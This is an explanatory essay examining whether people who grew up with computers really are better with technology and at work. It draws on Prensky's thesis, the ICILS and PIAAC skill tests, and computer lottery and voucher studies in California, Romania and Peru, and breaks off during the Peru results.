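# Do young people adapt better to new technology? The digital native thesis tested against evidence on skills and careers

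## The digital native claim and what would count as a test

A digital native is a person who grew up with computers and the internet and who, in the popular account, is fluent in them for that reason. The term implies a prediction that young people will master new technology easily, older people will struggle, and the young will do better at work as a result. Marc Prensky, an American writer and designer of learning games, gave the idea its present form in 2001, and education researchers have argued over it ever since. Economists have studied the prediction about jobs and pay, mostly without using the term.

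### What Prensky claimed

Teachers complained that students no longer learned as they used to. In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*, Prensky (2001) answered that the students themselves had changed. They were the first generations to spend their whole lives among computers, video games and mobile phones. By his figures, the average college graduate had spent over 10,000 hours playing video games and fewer than 5,000 reading. He concluded that such students "think and process information fundamentally differently" from their elders. He thought it very likely that their brains had physically changed too, and was certain that their thinking patterns had changed either way.

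The term "digital native" comes from a comparison with language. Prensky called young people "native speakers" of the digital language and everyone who came to it later a digital immigrant. In his account, immigrants can learn, some better than others, but they keep an accent, such as printing out their emails or reading the manual before trying a program. Much of his argument rests on this comparison. Adults who learn a foreign language usually do keep an accent, but Prensky assumed the same was true of computers without measuring how well younger and older people used them.

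In the second part of the essay, two months later, Prensky turned to neuroscience, with examples such as rats whose brains thickened in richer surroundings and blind people whose visual brain areas respond once they learn Braille. This evidence fits the thesis poorly, because he also stressed that the brain reorganizes itself throughout life. If it does, a person who takes up computers at forty should change as well.

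Prensky also never gave a birth year. Judd (2018), in *The rise and fall (?) of the digital natives*, points out that the 1980 cutoff was inferred from the age of college students in 2001. Other writers have used 1977, 1982 or 1984. Prensky's own example fits none of these dates well. He offered a video game his company built to teach engineering design software as a model of teaching for digital natives. But the software's users were engineers between 20 and 30, most of whom must have been born in the 1970s.

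### Why the idea spread, and what the critics said

Newspapers and magazines took up the idea first, and academics followed from about 2005. Judd found that Google Scholar listed about 18,400 citations of Prensky's essay by September 2017. Criticism did little to slow this. Judd also traced the most cited later works on the subject and saw no clear difference between the citation curves of favourable and critical works.

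Part of the appeal of the digital native idea is that it fits everyday experience. De Bruyckere (2019), in *Myth-busting*, describes asking teachers and parents whether they have ever needed a younger person's help with technology; most of them nod. Selwyn (2009), in *The digital native*, traces the image of the expert child back to the computer hackers and video gamers of the 1970s, before the label existed. Eynon, in *The myth of the digital native*, says the idea mainly benefits the commercial sector, because it encourages parents to buy devices, and adds that it gives policymakers a handy shorthand. People have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. NAIS's *Rethinking the Term “Digital Native”*, from the US association of independent schools, describes well-meaning adults who assume that children are uniquely suited to AI because they are digital natives.

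Critics mainly object that the digital native claim had not been tested. Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008), in *The ‘digital natives’ debate*, found that the founding texts relied on anecdotes and appeals to common sense, and they compared the debate to a moral panic because of its urgent language. They cited a survey of 4,374 students at 13 American institutions in which nearly everyone used email and word processors but only about 21% made their own content for the web. Selwyn likewise found that the literature rested on informal observation and anecdote, and described most young people's actual use of technology as passive and unspectacular. Kirschner and De Bruyckere (2017), in *The myths of the digital native and the multitasker*, concluded that growing up with digital technology does not by itself make anyone skilled with information.

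The most direct test came from Britain. Helsper and Eynon (2009), in *Digital natives*, used a 2007 survey of 2,350 people aged 14 and over, of whom 1,578 used the internet. They listed the behaviour expected of a digital native, such as multitasking, confidence online and going to the internet first for information, and tested what predicted it. Younger people showed more of it, but the number of different things a person did online was a better predictor than age on every measure. For going to the internet first, the standardized coefficient, which puts predictors on a common scale, was 0.38 for the number of online activities and 0.14 for age. Education and years of experience online also predicted some of the measures.

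This is good evidence against a sharp divide between generations, but weaker evidence that youth brings no advantage. Young people did more things online to begin with, so some of the effect attributed to breadth of use may be due to age. The outcomes were also self-reported habits and abilities. De Bruyckere's summary that age and internet know-how are unrelated goes too far, because younger users in the British data rated their own skill higher, though the correlation was a modest 0.20. Critics favour the finding that young people differ a great deal among themselves, but it refutes only the claim that all of them are experts, since a generation can vary widely and still be better on average.

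### Four links in the chain

The thesis is easier to test in parts. As a forecast about careers, it depends on four claims, and a different kind of finding would count against each.

The digital native thesis requires that early access to a technology builds skill. Early access here means having and using the technology in childhood or youth, whether or not anyone teaches the child to use it. The thesis would be weakened if two comparable groups of children, one with computers and one without, scored the same on a later test of computer skill. Comparable groups are hard to find because of what researchers call selection. People who have a thing may already have differed from people who lack it, which makes comparing them misleading. Families that buy a computer tend to have more money and schooling than other families, and their children would probably do better on many tests even without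 the computer.

The skill has to go beyond basic commands. Opening a link or saving a file is operational skill, while finding, judging and using digital information, such as checking whether a website can be trusted, is evaluative skill. Bennett and colleagues note that knowing how to look up cheats for a computer game may have nothing to do with judging a website for a school project. Fraillon, in *Digital Natives*, reports that eighth-grade students in an international test roughly fit this pattern, handling the commands well and the judging badly. Because the thesis compares young with old, their poor judgement counts against the link only if adults do as well or better on the same tasks.

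The skill also has to carry over, both to work and to later technologies. A child who was at ease with the web pages of 1999 later encountered spreadsheets and company databases, then smartphones, then AI systems. The thesis would fail here if people with early access to one technology learned the next one no faster than people of the same age without it. Economists have reason to expect that some skill will not carry over, since skill with one generation of a technology can lose its value when the next replaces it. Inside Higher Ed reports that Kirschner and De Bruyckere reject this part of the thesis outright, holding that digital natives are not inherently better equipped to learn new technologies than people born before 1984. Studies of what students do online cannot test whether skill carries over, because they do not cover later technologies or jobs.

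Finally, early access has to lead to better jobs or pay. Economists use the term human capital for skills and knowledge that raise what a person can earn, and the digital native thesis amounts to saying that a generation acquired it simply by playing. Evidence that people with early access earned no more, years later, than otherwise similar people without it would count against the thesis. Occupations that a technology has changed provide a second test. Incumbents are workers who were already in the occupation when the technology arrived, and entrants are those who joined afterwards. If the thesis is right, entrants who grew up with the technology should do better than incumbents who had to learn it on the job.

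The links can hold or fail separately, so evidence for the last link does not show that the first one holds. Entrants might overtake incumbents because they are cheaper to hire, or because employers design the new jobs around people with no old habits to drop. Neither reason depends on having grown up with computers.

### Three different reasons why the young might do better

If 22-year-olds learn a new program faster than 55-year-olds, there are at least three possible explanations. People who talk about digital natives tend not to distinguish between them.

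One possibility is an age effect, in which young people are better at any task where neither young nor old have a head start from earlier practice. De Bruyckere allows something like this when he notes that preschoolers seem to beat graduate students at working out how a piece of technology operates. This advantage would have nothing to do with computers, since young people in 1900 would also have had it and today's young people would lose it as they got older.

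Another is a cohort effect. A birth cohort is people born in the same years, and the claim is that those born after about 1980 are better with digital technology for life because they grew up with it. This is what Prensky meant when he compared the difference to an accent, which people keep as they age.

The last is an incentive to learn, which is stronger for young people because they have more years left to benefit. A course that costs $2,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $400 a year recovers its cost in five years. It would be worth taking for a 25-year-old with four decades of work ahead but not for a 62-year-old who plans to retire at 65, even if both would learn equally fast. Not learning the new program would then be a sensible choice for the older worker, and a later retirement or a cheaper course would change it.

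It matters which explanation is right, because the oldest digital natives, by the usual 1980 birth-year cutoff, are 46 in 2026. If Prensky's cohort claim holds and their fluency carries over to later technologies, they should take to AI about as easily as 20-year-olds. If their advantage came only from age, they are now losing it. If it came from incentives, they should fall somewhere in between, since they have perhaps twenty years left to benefit from the effort of learning.

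### Why one survey cannot tell age from cohort

Even a good survey of people of all ages cannot separate the effect of age from that of birth cohort, because the year of the survey equals a person's birth year plus their age. In a survey taken in 2010, everyone aged 20 was born around 1990 and everyone aged 50 around 1960. Nobody in the sample is both 20 and born in 1960, so any difference between the young and the old is equally a difference between late and early cohorts.

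In a made-up example, surveys in 2010 and 2020 give people a computer test scored out of 100. In 2010, the average score falls steadily with age, from 70 at age 20 to 40 at age 50. This could happen because skill depends only on age and everyone loses a point a year. It could also happen because skill depends only on birth year, with each cohort scoring a point higher than the one born a year earlier and nobody getting worse with age.

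| Age at survey | 2010, either history | 2020, if only age matters | 2020, if only birth year matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The first survey gives the same scores whether age or birth year is what matters, but the second does not. People born in 1990 scored 70 at age 20. At age 30, they score 60 if age is what matters and still 70 if birth year is.

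A second survey introduces another problem, the period effect, which is a change that affects people of all ages between surveys. If skill falls by a point a year with age, but easier software raises every score by 10 over the decade, the 2020 scores are 80, 70, 60 and 50, the same as in the last column of the table. A researcher could not tell from these scores whether people born later are more skilled throughout their lives, or whether everyone's skill declines with age while software became easier to use.

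More surveys do not solve the problem. If a person's score is *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year, then adding any number *k* to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* leaves every score unchanged, because age plus birth year always equals survey year. Infinitely many combinations of steady age, period and cohort trends therefore fit the same data equally well. To choose among them, a researcher has to assume something from outside the data, for instance that one of the trends is absent.

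Prensky claimed a discontinuity between generations, which makes his thesis easier to test than a vaguer one. There should be a step between people born just before 1980 and people born just after, and even a single survey can be checked for it. In Helsper and Eynon's 2007 survey, people born in 1980 were in the group aged 25 to 34. The share of internet users who called their own skills good or excellent declined gradually, from 76% at ages 18 to 24 to 72% at 25 to 34 and 65% at 35 to 44, then fell to 49% at 45 to 54. One survey can't show whether that larger fall comes from reaching the mid-forties or from being born before the early 1960s, but it is about two decades away from the 1980 birth date where the thesis puts the break.

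Another solution is to compare people of the same age. If a lottery gives computers to some children in a school year and not to others, the two groups have the same age, birth year and test year, and the lottery also removes selection. Such a trial measures only how access to that year's computers affected those children.

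## What tests of digital skill show about young people

In the 2007 British survey, younger internet users rated their own skills higher than older ones did, but nobody checked the ratings. To check such ratings, researchers have to give people computer tasks and score the results. The largest such test for young people is the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS). The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), a cooperative of national research institutions, ran it in 2013, 2018 and 2023.

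### How the test works

Almost 133,000 eighth-graders, most of them about 14 years old, took the test in 2023. Each student works through two half-hour modules from a pool of seven, as Fraillon (2024) describes in *An International Perspective on Digital Literacy*. A module has an everyday theme, such as a school trip. It starts with short tasks, most taking less than a minute, and ends with a long one, such as making an information sheet about a walking tour for classmates. Students work with text editors, web pages and presentation tools that IEA built for the test. The icons and menus follow common conventions, so students don't need to know any particular company's product.

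IEA can compare the three rounds because it keeps some modules secret and reuses them. Four of the seven modules in 2023 had appeared in 2018, and two of those had also appeared in 2013. IEA fixed the scale in 2013, setting the average at 500 and the standard deviation (how widely scores spread around the average) at 100. It then divided the scale into levels and described what students at each level can do.

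| Level | Score | What students at this level can do | Share of students, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | under 407 | Carry out only the simplest commands, with explicit instructions | 24% |
| 1 | 407 to 491 | Complete basic information tasks under direct instruction | 27% |
| 2 | 492 to 575 | Complete basic information tasks and make simple documents with a standard layout | 34% |
| 3 | 576 to 660 | Work independently when gathering and managing information | 14% |
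| 4 | 661 and over | Judge sources and keep an audience in mind | 1% |

Level 2 gets the most attention because the European Commission counts students below it as low achievers. These students can follow simple instructions on a computer, but they don't show that they can evaluate information or make decisions on their own. The Commission wants fewer than 15% of eighth-graders to be below Level 2 by 2030. In 2023 the average across countries was 51%, the sum of the first two rows of the table. Summaries of the results differ slightly. Fraillon's report puts "nearly half" of students below Level 2, while IEA announced the same results as almost 50% at or above it.

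The international average depends heavily on which countries take part. In Korea, the highest-scoring country, 27% of students were below Level 2, and in Azerbaijan, the lowest-scoring, 96% were. A fall in the average from one round to the next could result solely from new countries joining. Trends are meaningful only for countries that took part more than once with good samples.

### Skill fell while computer use rose

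Fraillon calculated in *Digital Natives—Reality or Myth?* that the share of students at Level 2 or above fell by an average of 11 percentage points between 2013 and 2023 in the seven countries with comparable results for both years. Over the same decade, the share who used computers or other digital technology at school every day rose by an average of 39 points.

| Country | Level 2 or above, 2013 | Level 2 or above, 2023 | Change in points | Daily use at school for schoolwork, 2023 |
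|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 72% | 73% | +1 | 22% |
| Slovak Republic | 67% | 59% | −8 | 17% |
| Croatia | 64% | 53% | −11 | 21% |
| Germany | 71% | 59% | −12 | 25% |
| Czech Republic | 85% | 72% | −13 | 16% |
| Slovenia | 64% | 49% | −15 | 11% |
| Norway | 76% | 60% | −16 | 72% |

The Czech Republic had almost met the Commission's target in 2013, when 15% of its students were below Level 2, but by 2023 the figure was 28%. Results varied more in countries with comparable data only for 2018 and 2023. The share of students at Level 2 or above fell by 16 points in Denmark and 10 in Finland, rose by 6 in Luxembourg, and hardly moved in France or Uruguay. It rose by 17 points in Italy, but Italian students took the 2018 test near the beginning of the school year and the 2023 test near the end.

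The average American score also fell, from 519 in 2018 to 482 in 2023, according to *U.S. Eighth-Graders' Scores Decline on International Assessment* (2024) from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency. Participation in the 2023 American sample fell short of IEA's standard, so the size of the drop is less certain than in most other countries. NCES commissioner Peggy Carr said the results raised questions about students "who have been dubbed 'digital natives'" because they were born around the time the iPhone went on sale.

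IEA tests the same grade in every round, so age does not explain changes in scores over time. The students tested in 2013 were born around 1999 and those tested in 2023 around 2009. Smartphones and tablets became far more common between the two rounds, so the later group should have done better if growing up among digital devices were enough to make people skilled. It did worse in six of the seven countries and no better in the other. The difference could be a cohort effect or a period effect, but neither would support the digital native thesis.

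This does not show that using computers lowers skill. In Norway, where 72% of students used digital technology daily for schoolwork, the share at Level 2 fell by 16 points. It fell by nearly as much in Slovenia, where only 11% of students used it daily. Korean students also reported more daily use at school in 2023 than in 2013, and their results didn't fall. The declines did not follow the amount of use in any simple way, but comparing seven countries that differ in many other ways can't rule out some harm from heavy use. The 39-point rise is also somewhat uncertain, because IEA asked about computers in 2013 and used a broader term, information and communications technology, in the later rounds.

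A more likely explanation is that students were getting worse at schoolwork in general. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds every few years through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). OECD (2026) found that average reading scores in its member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, equivalent to about a year and a half of learning, and mathematics scores fell by 22 points. Most ICILS tasks involve reading instructions and web pages, so weaker readers would probably score lower even if their computer skills were unchanged. The pandemic also closed schools between the second and third rounds of ICILS.

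Results from a second ICILS test, which only some countries take, weakly support the same conclusion. It measures computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could carry out. Between 2018 and 2023, Finnish students lost 24 points on the main test but only 7 on computational thinking, and German students lost 16 and 7. The 7-point falls were small enough to be due to chance. We would expect these results if students had become worse at handling text and information while their grasp of how computers work stayed about the same. Danish students lost ground on both tests, however, so the pattern isn't consistent.

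### Opening a link and judging a website

The tasks that students found easiest in 2023 were mostly operational. On average across countries, 94% opened at least one of two links in a document, 73% opened both, and 87% downloaded a file from a chat message.

Students found it much harder to evaluate information. Only 24% could describe one way to find evidence that a website is reliable, and 4% could describe two. When students compared two articles on the same topic, 19% could point to a piece of evidence about how biased they were. About a third could give one reason to trust or distrust a website that anyone can edit.

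One task used an invented website selling a health supplement called OregaLife. Students had to say whether its information was trustworthy and explain why. IEA accepted any of several reasons, such as that the site cited no sources or that its only testimonial was anonymous. On average, 16% of students gave an acceptable reason, with country figures from 1% in Azerbaijan to 50% in Korea.

The test format may explain part of the gap between easy and hard tasks. Students show that they can open a link by opening it, but to show that they can judge a website they have to write an explanation. A 14-year-old who rightly distrusts the supplement seller but can't say why would get no credit. This probably makes students look somewhat worse at judging websites than they are, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the reasons that earned credit were simple.

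Students were also far more confident than their results justified. On average, 84% said they could judge at least moderately well whether to trust information on the internet. Fraillon suggests that students may overestimate their ability because they find basic commands easy and believe their generation is naturally skilled. This is plausible, but ICILS did not test it. "Moderately well" is also a loose standard, and a student who correctly distrusts obvious scams might reasonably claim to meet it.

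Self-ratings do give some idea of which students are more skilled, but they greatly overstate how skilled those students are. Fraillon sorted 30 countries into three equal groups by how confident their students were. On nearly all the evaluative tasks, slightly more students succeeded in the more confident groups. Within countries, students who felt confident with ordinary computer programs also tended to score higher.

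Much of the research on digital natives relies on people's ratings of their own skills, because surveys are cheaper than tests. Younger people in Britain rated their skills slightly higher than older people did, but the difference could reflect skill, confidence, or both. If young people are more overconfident than older people, self-ratings will exaggerate their advantage. ICILS can't show whether they are, because it measures neither the confidence nor the skill of adults.

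PISA's 2025 round included a new assessment of digital skills, Learning in the Digital World. OECD has released early results on computational problem solving, which means breaking complex problems into small steps and solving them with digital tools. Almost two-thirds of 15-year-olds in OECD countries reached the level that OECD treats as adequate. According to OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, about 26% reached the top two levels and 5% fell below the lowest. The full results are due in May 2027.

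These figures look better than those from ICILS but don't contradict them, because the PISA students were about a year older, the two tests cover different skills, and each organization sets its own threshold for adequate performance. Only half of the PISA students reached the adequate level in computational problem solving and also had basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. So roughly one student in seven was competent with digital problems but lacked basic proficiency in at least one of those subjects. This small minority comes closest to the popular image of a digital native, who is good with technology whatever their school marks.

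### How young people compare with adults

ICILS and PISA test only students, so they can't show whether young people are better with technology than their elders. OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC, gives the same test to people aged 16 to 65, so it can compare ages. The first round, around 2012, tested how well people solve problems with computers. The 2023 round replaced this with a test of adaptive problem solving, so the two rounds can't be used to measure a trend. Adaptive problem solving means working out what a problem is, finding the relevant information and carrying out a solution, including when the situation changes along the way. OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* explains that people at Level 1 can solve only simple problems that stay the same while they work on them. On average, 29% of adults were at Level 1 or below, and 5% reached the highest level.

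The newer test is less directly about computers, but it measures something close to the ability that the digital native thesis attributes to young people, because people who adapt easily to new technology should be good at solving problems that change.

According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, people aged 25 to 34 had the highest average scores, followed by those aged 16 to 24, and people aged 55 to 65 had the lowest. The 25-to-34 group came first in 16 of 31 countries and economies, and the 16-to-24 group in 14. In the Slovak Republic, people aged 35 to 44 came first.

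The size of the advantage varies by country. In England, people aged 16 to 24 scored 269, according to FE Week, an English newspaper on further education. English adults as a whole scored 259, so the young were ahead by about 10 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. FE Week compared the young people's score with an OECD average of 250.6, but that average covers adults of all ages in all the OECD countries tested. The gap was larger in Singapore, where the same age group scored 276, according to Human Resources Online. Singaporean adults as a whole scored 252, a difference of about half a standard deviation. In both countries the young must lead older adults by slightly more than this, because the average for all adults includes the young.

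These results suggest that young people have some advantage, but they give less support to the idea that it comes from growing up with computers. If it did, the youngest group should have come first, since its members had the most exposure as children, but on average they came second. This is only weak evidence against the thesis, because many people aged 16 to 24 were still in school or university and still learning the skills that the test measures.

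A stronger objection is that the same age pattern appears in skills that have little to do with growing up online. In literacy, the 25-to-34 group had the highest average score in 15 countries and economies, and the 16-to-24 group in 14. In numeracy the figures were 14 and 12. People aged 55 to 65 had the lowest average in nearly every country in both subjects. Whatever makes younger adults better at reading and arithmetic probably also makes them better at adaptive problem solving, so growing up with computers may explain little of their advantage.

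Education may explain part of the difference in scores between younger and older adults. Between 2000 and 2021, the share of 25-to-34-year-olds with a degree or similar qualification rose from 27% to 48% in OECD countries, so younger adults have spent longer in education than their parents did. Scores also differ much more by education than by age. OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* reports that people aged 25 to 34 scored 15 points higher in literacy than people aged 45 to 54. The gap between adults with tertiary education and adults who had not finished upper secondary school was 76 points. Ageing could also explain part of the pattern, but OECD notes that a single round of the survey cannot separate the effects of ageing from differences between cohorts.

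English numeracy results show how quickly young people's position relative to all adults can change. In 2012, people aged 16 to 24 scored 256.3, below the English adult average of 261.8. In 2023, people of the same age scored 275.6, above the adult average of 268.8. Both groups were born after 1980 and would count as digital natives. Numeracy is not a digital skill, but this change is a reason not to treat the young people in any one survey as typical of a generation.

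Young Koreans do well on both kinds of test. Asia Business Daily's *The Younger the Age, the Higher the Competency Level* reports that younger Korean adults scored higher than older ones. Korean adults as a whole scored 238 in adaptive problem solving, below the OECD average of 251, while Korean eighth-graders had the highest ICILS score of any country. Yet in 2023, 60% of those students had been using computers for less than five years, compared with an average of 49% across countries. Younger Koreans seem to have an advantage over older ones without unusually early access to computers.

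None of these tests shows whether older people are better than teenagers at judging websites. The nearest evidence is PIAAC's literacy test, because judging a source partly depends on careful reading. The OECD's description of the highest literacy level suggests that people at that level may be able to evaluate the reliability of unfamiliar sources, but only about 1% of adults reach it, and the test had no tasks hard enough to confirm that they have this ability. Naming one way to check a website is much easier, so adults wouldn't necessarily fail the ICILS tasks. Still, careful judgement of sources appears to be rare at every age, and people in their late fifties and sixties, who have the lowest literacy scores, are unlikely to be the best at it. Adults in their late twenties probably do better than 14-year-olds, but we would expect that from their extra years of education, whatever technology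 they grew up with.

### Skill varies widely within a generation

In these tests, the differences among eighth-graders in a single country are larger than any difference between generations. On average, a student at the 90th percentile of their country's ICILS results scored 226 points higher than one at the 10th. This gap spans more than two and a half levels and is slightly larger than the gap between the average scores of Korea and Azerbaijan. By comparison, the largest fall in any of the seven countries between 2013 and 2023 was 35 points, in Norway.

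Family background accounts for part of the variation. Fraillon's report compares the average scores of students from different kinds of homes.

| Students compared, ICILS 2023 | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a parent has a university degree | 464 | 497 | 33 |
| Whether a parent has a higher-status occupation | 464 | 505 | 41 |
| Fewer than 26 books at home, or more | 448 | 496 | 48 |
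| Whether a computer is always available for schoolwork | 456 | 497 | 41 |
| Less than five years' experience with computers, or more | 465 | 492 | 27 |

Students with a graduate parent outscored those without one in every country, by margins from 17 points in Croatia to 53 in Hungary. Girls also tended to do better than boys, with a gap of 25 points in the United States.

The number of books at home is more strongly related to computer skill than the number of years spent using computers. The books themselves probably don't teach computer skills. Researchers ask about them because homes with many books tend to have educated parents who read and help with schoolwork. Such parents seem to matter at least as much to a child's digital skill as an early start with a device.

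Family background still matters in adulthood. In PIAAC, people with at least one tertiary-educated parent scored 42 points higher in adaptive problem solving than people whose parents had not finished upper secondary school. That gap is larger than young people's advantage over all adults in either England or Singapore. A 50-year-old from an educated family may well be a better problem solver than a 20-year-old digital native from a less educated one.

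Background also seems to affect what young people get out of technology once they have it. Salza and Samuel (2025), in *Digital engagement and youth*, reviewed 57 studies of how digital activities affect young people's education, health and other outcomes. The effects depended on the activity and the outcome, and young people from better-off families generally benefited more. The review counted only whether each result pointed towards benefit or harm, so it doesn't show how much more they benefited.

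The last row of the table is the most favourable to the digital native thesis, because it suggests that early access builds skill. Students with at least five years' experience scored 27 points higher, almost a third of a standard deviation, and they scored higher in every country. The difference was 58 points in Azerbaijan and 54 in Kosovo, where few children start early, but only 10 in Germany, 9 in France and 3 in Slovenia.

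Selection would produce this pattern. In a poorer country, a child who has had a computer for five years probably comes from an unusually wealthy or educated family, while in a richer country early starters are less unusual. The same pattern would appear if computers did improve skills, but mainly where few people have them. The 2018 round offers some evidence for selection. Students with more computers at home scored higher in most countries, but the relationship weakened once researchers accounted for personal and social background, so at least part of the apparent benefit came from the kinds of families that buy computers.

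## Whether owning a computer builds skill and raises earnings

Selection may explain why students with long experience of computers did better in the 2023 ICILS test, and it can distort nearly every comparison between people who own a computer and people who don't. In the United States in 2003, 94% of children in families with incomes above $60,000 had a computer at home, compared with fewer than half of those in families with incomes below $30,000. *Home Computers and Educational Outcomes*, by Fairlie, Beltran and Das, takes these figures from a government survey and reports that, after adjusting for family background, teenagers with a home computer were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish high school than those without one.

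Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that a survey records. Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital*, describe an earlier American comparison in which school enrolment was over 10 points higher among teenagers with home computers. The gap shrank to 1.4 points after adjustment for family income, parents' education and similar factors. If recorded differences explain that much, unrecorded ones, such as how much parents value education, could explain much of the rest. Fairlie and colleagues tested for this by checking whether owning a dictionary, or getting a computer at a later date, also predicted graduation, as both should if a computer were only a mark of an ambitious family. Neither did so strongly. The check is sensible, but it would miss some cases, such as parents buying a computer just when a child starts to take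 school seriously.

A lottery avoids the problem because winners and losers will be alike on average, even in ways nobody records. Any later gap between the groups comes from either the computers or chance, and researchers can calculate how large a gap chance alone is likely to produce.

### A lottery at a Californian college

Fairlie and Bahr, in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings, employment and college*, report the first trial of this kind to follow people's earnings. In autumn 2006, Butte College, a public two-year college in northern California, wrote to all 1,042 of its new full-time students on financial aid and offered them a chance to win a free computer. There were 286 applicants and enough money for 141 computers, which were refurbished desktops with office software. More than 90% of the winners collected theirs by the end of November. The students were 25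 years old on average, and most had household incomes below $20,000. About 29% already owned a computer.

Nearly two years later, the researchers asked both groups to rate their own computer skills. About two-thirds of the winners chose "excellent" or "very good", compared with half of the losers. The two groups were alike at the start, so family background can't explain the difference. But about a third of the students did not answer the survey, and nobody tested the skills of those who did. Part of the gap could come from confidence, which a computer at home might raise faster than skill.

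Fairlie and Bahr measured earnings with California's unemployment insurance records rather than self-reports. The records cover most jobs in the state apart from self-employment and federal or military work, and the study used the 28 quarters from 2007 to 2013. Counting quarters with no earnings, the losers earned an average of $2,808 a quarter and the winners $2,640. After adjustment for small differences in background, the winners earned $254 less, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They were about $360 ahead in the first year, $820 behind in the fourth and close to level in the last two years.

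The winners were no more likely to have a job. They were also no more likely to be in college, so longer schooling was not holding down their earnings. Fairlie and Bahr also found no clear effect when they looked separately at men and women, minority and other students, or younger and older students.

They then asked what an ordinary survey would have suggested. They used the Current Population Survey, a large official survey of American households, to compare computer owners with non-owners in 2011, adjusting for education, age, home ownership and much else.

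| Outcome | Lottery winners compared with losers, 2007 to 2013 | Computer owners compared with non-owners, 2011 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per quarter | $254 lower | $693 to $959 higher |
| Share with a job | 6 points lower to 2 points higher, depending on the year | 7 to 12 points higher |
| Share in college | 5 points lower to 4 points higher, depending on the year | 12 to 16 points higher |

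The survey figures for earnings and jobs cover people aged 18 to 34 with some college education, the group most like the Butte students, and the college figures cover people aged 18 to 24. Fairlie and Bahr also matched each computer owner with the most similar non-owners, a common way of dealing with selection, and the estimated gains in earnings rose. They concluded that such surveys may overstate what computer skills are worth.

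The trial is too small to show that computers had no effect on earnings. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of $937 a quarter to a gain of $429. A gain of $429 would be 15% of the losers' average earnings, much more than a second-hand desktop should be expected to produce. By the usual standard, a study with this much noise has a good chance of detecting only gains of around 35% or more. The Butte results are therefore evidence against a large benefit, but the trial would probably have missed a gain of 5% or 10%.

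The trial also measured the effect of winning a computer, which is smaller than the effect of owning one because some of the losers had a computer too. By 2008, 28% of the losers who answered the survey had acquired a new one, and Fairlie and Bahr do not know how many did so later. If winning raised the share of students with a computer by only 50 percentage points over the whole period, the effect of owning one would be twice the effect of winning, and the top of the range would be about $860 a quarter, which is above the lowest survey figure. The lottery results make the survey figures doubtful, especially for jobs and college, but do not rule out all of them.

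If the computers did raise skill but not pay, one reason may be that employers train people in the software they need or care more about other things learned at college, as Fairlie and Bahr suggest. Students who were not given a computer may also have caught up by buying their own. Low computer use at work is probably not an explanation, since 85% of workers with community college degrees use a computer on the job.

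### Vouchers in Romania

The Butte students were adults, whereas the digital native thesis is about people who had computers as children. Better evidence on children comes from Romania, where the government gave low-income families vouchers worth 200 euros towards a computer. In 2008, 52,212 eligible families applied. The government ranked them by income per family member and gave vouchers to the poorest 35,484, which put the cutoff at 62.58 lei (about $27) per person a month.

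Families just below the cutoff received a voucher and families just above it didn't, although their incomes were almost the same. Families couldn't arrange to fall just below the cutoff, because it depended on how many families applied and how poor they were. Comparing families close to the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design, is therefore much like comparing the winners and losers of a lottery.

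Malamud and Pop-Eleches interviewed 3,354 of the families about a year later. Near the cutoff, a voucher raised the chance of having a computer at home by more than 50 percentage points, and children in the winning families used one for about three more hours a week. These children scored 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher on a 12-question multiple-choice test of computer knowledge. They also rated themselves as better at operating a computer and using its programs, but no better at email or the web, and only 14% of the families had internet access.

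The voucher also lowered children's marks in mathematics, English and Romanian by about a third of a standard deviation. Children in winning families mostly used the computers for games, and they were less likely to read for pleasure every day. The education ministry had offered voucher winners 530 multimedia lessons and encouraged retailers to install them free, yet only 9% of the families had educational software installed, while 65% had games. In families where parents had rules about homework, the loss in marks was about half as large, with no loss of computer skill. Parents who set such rules may differ in other ways, though, so the rules may not explain the smaller loss.

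Malamud and Pop-Eleches then compared children who had a computer with children who didn't, as an ordinary survey would, using only families that had not won a voucher. The owners had higher marks. A researcher with only this comparison would have concluded that computers improve schoolwork, when the vouchers made it worse.

Owners scored higher than non-owners on the computer skills test, and the gap was about as large as the effect of ownership estimated from the vouchers. Selection therefore distorted the comparison of school marks far more than the comparison of computer skill. This gives some reason to think that experienced students in poorer countries score higher on ICILS partly because of what they learned from their computers.

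In the Romanian survey of children aged 7 to 22, the younger ones gained more than the older ones in self-rated computer fluency, which fits the digital native thesis well. If this is right, an early start has some extra value. Malamud and Pop-Eleches treat the result as suggestive, and they could not say whether the older children would eventually have caught up. Their survey of families who had applied in 2005 pointed towards lasting gains in computer skill after four years, but it covered only 647 families, too few to be sure.

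### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a project begun at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a cheap, sturdy laptop called the XO for children in poor countries. Peru received about 902,000 of them, more than any other country. The XO is useful for testing whether skill carries over to other computers, because it was unlike the ones people use at work. It came with 39 programs, including a word processor, a paint program and puzzles, and could not run Windows software.

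For *One Laptop per Child at Home* (2015), Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues gave about 1,000 XO laptops to randomly chosen primary school children in Lima to use at home. These children scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on a test of skill with the XO than children who did not receive one, but their teachers reported that they put less effort into schoolwork.

*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial of whether pupils learned anything beyond how to use the XO laptop. It followed 531 rural primary schools, 296 of which the government had picked at random to receive a laptop for every pupil from 2009. In 2013, the researchers tested fifth- and sixth-graders in 140 of the schools.

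| Skill tested in 2013 | Effect of being in a laptop school, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Using the XO laptop | 0.41 |
| Using an ordinary computer | 0.17, barely distinguishable from chance |
| Using the internet | No effect |

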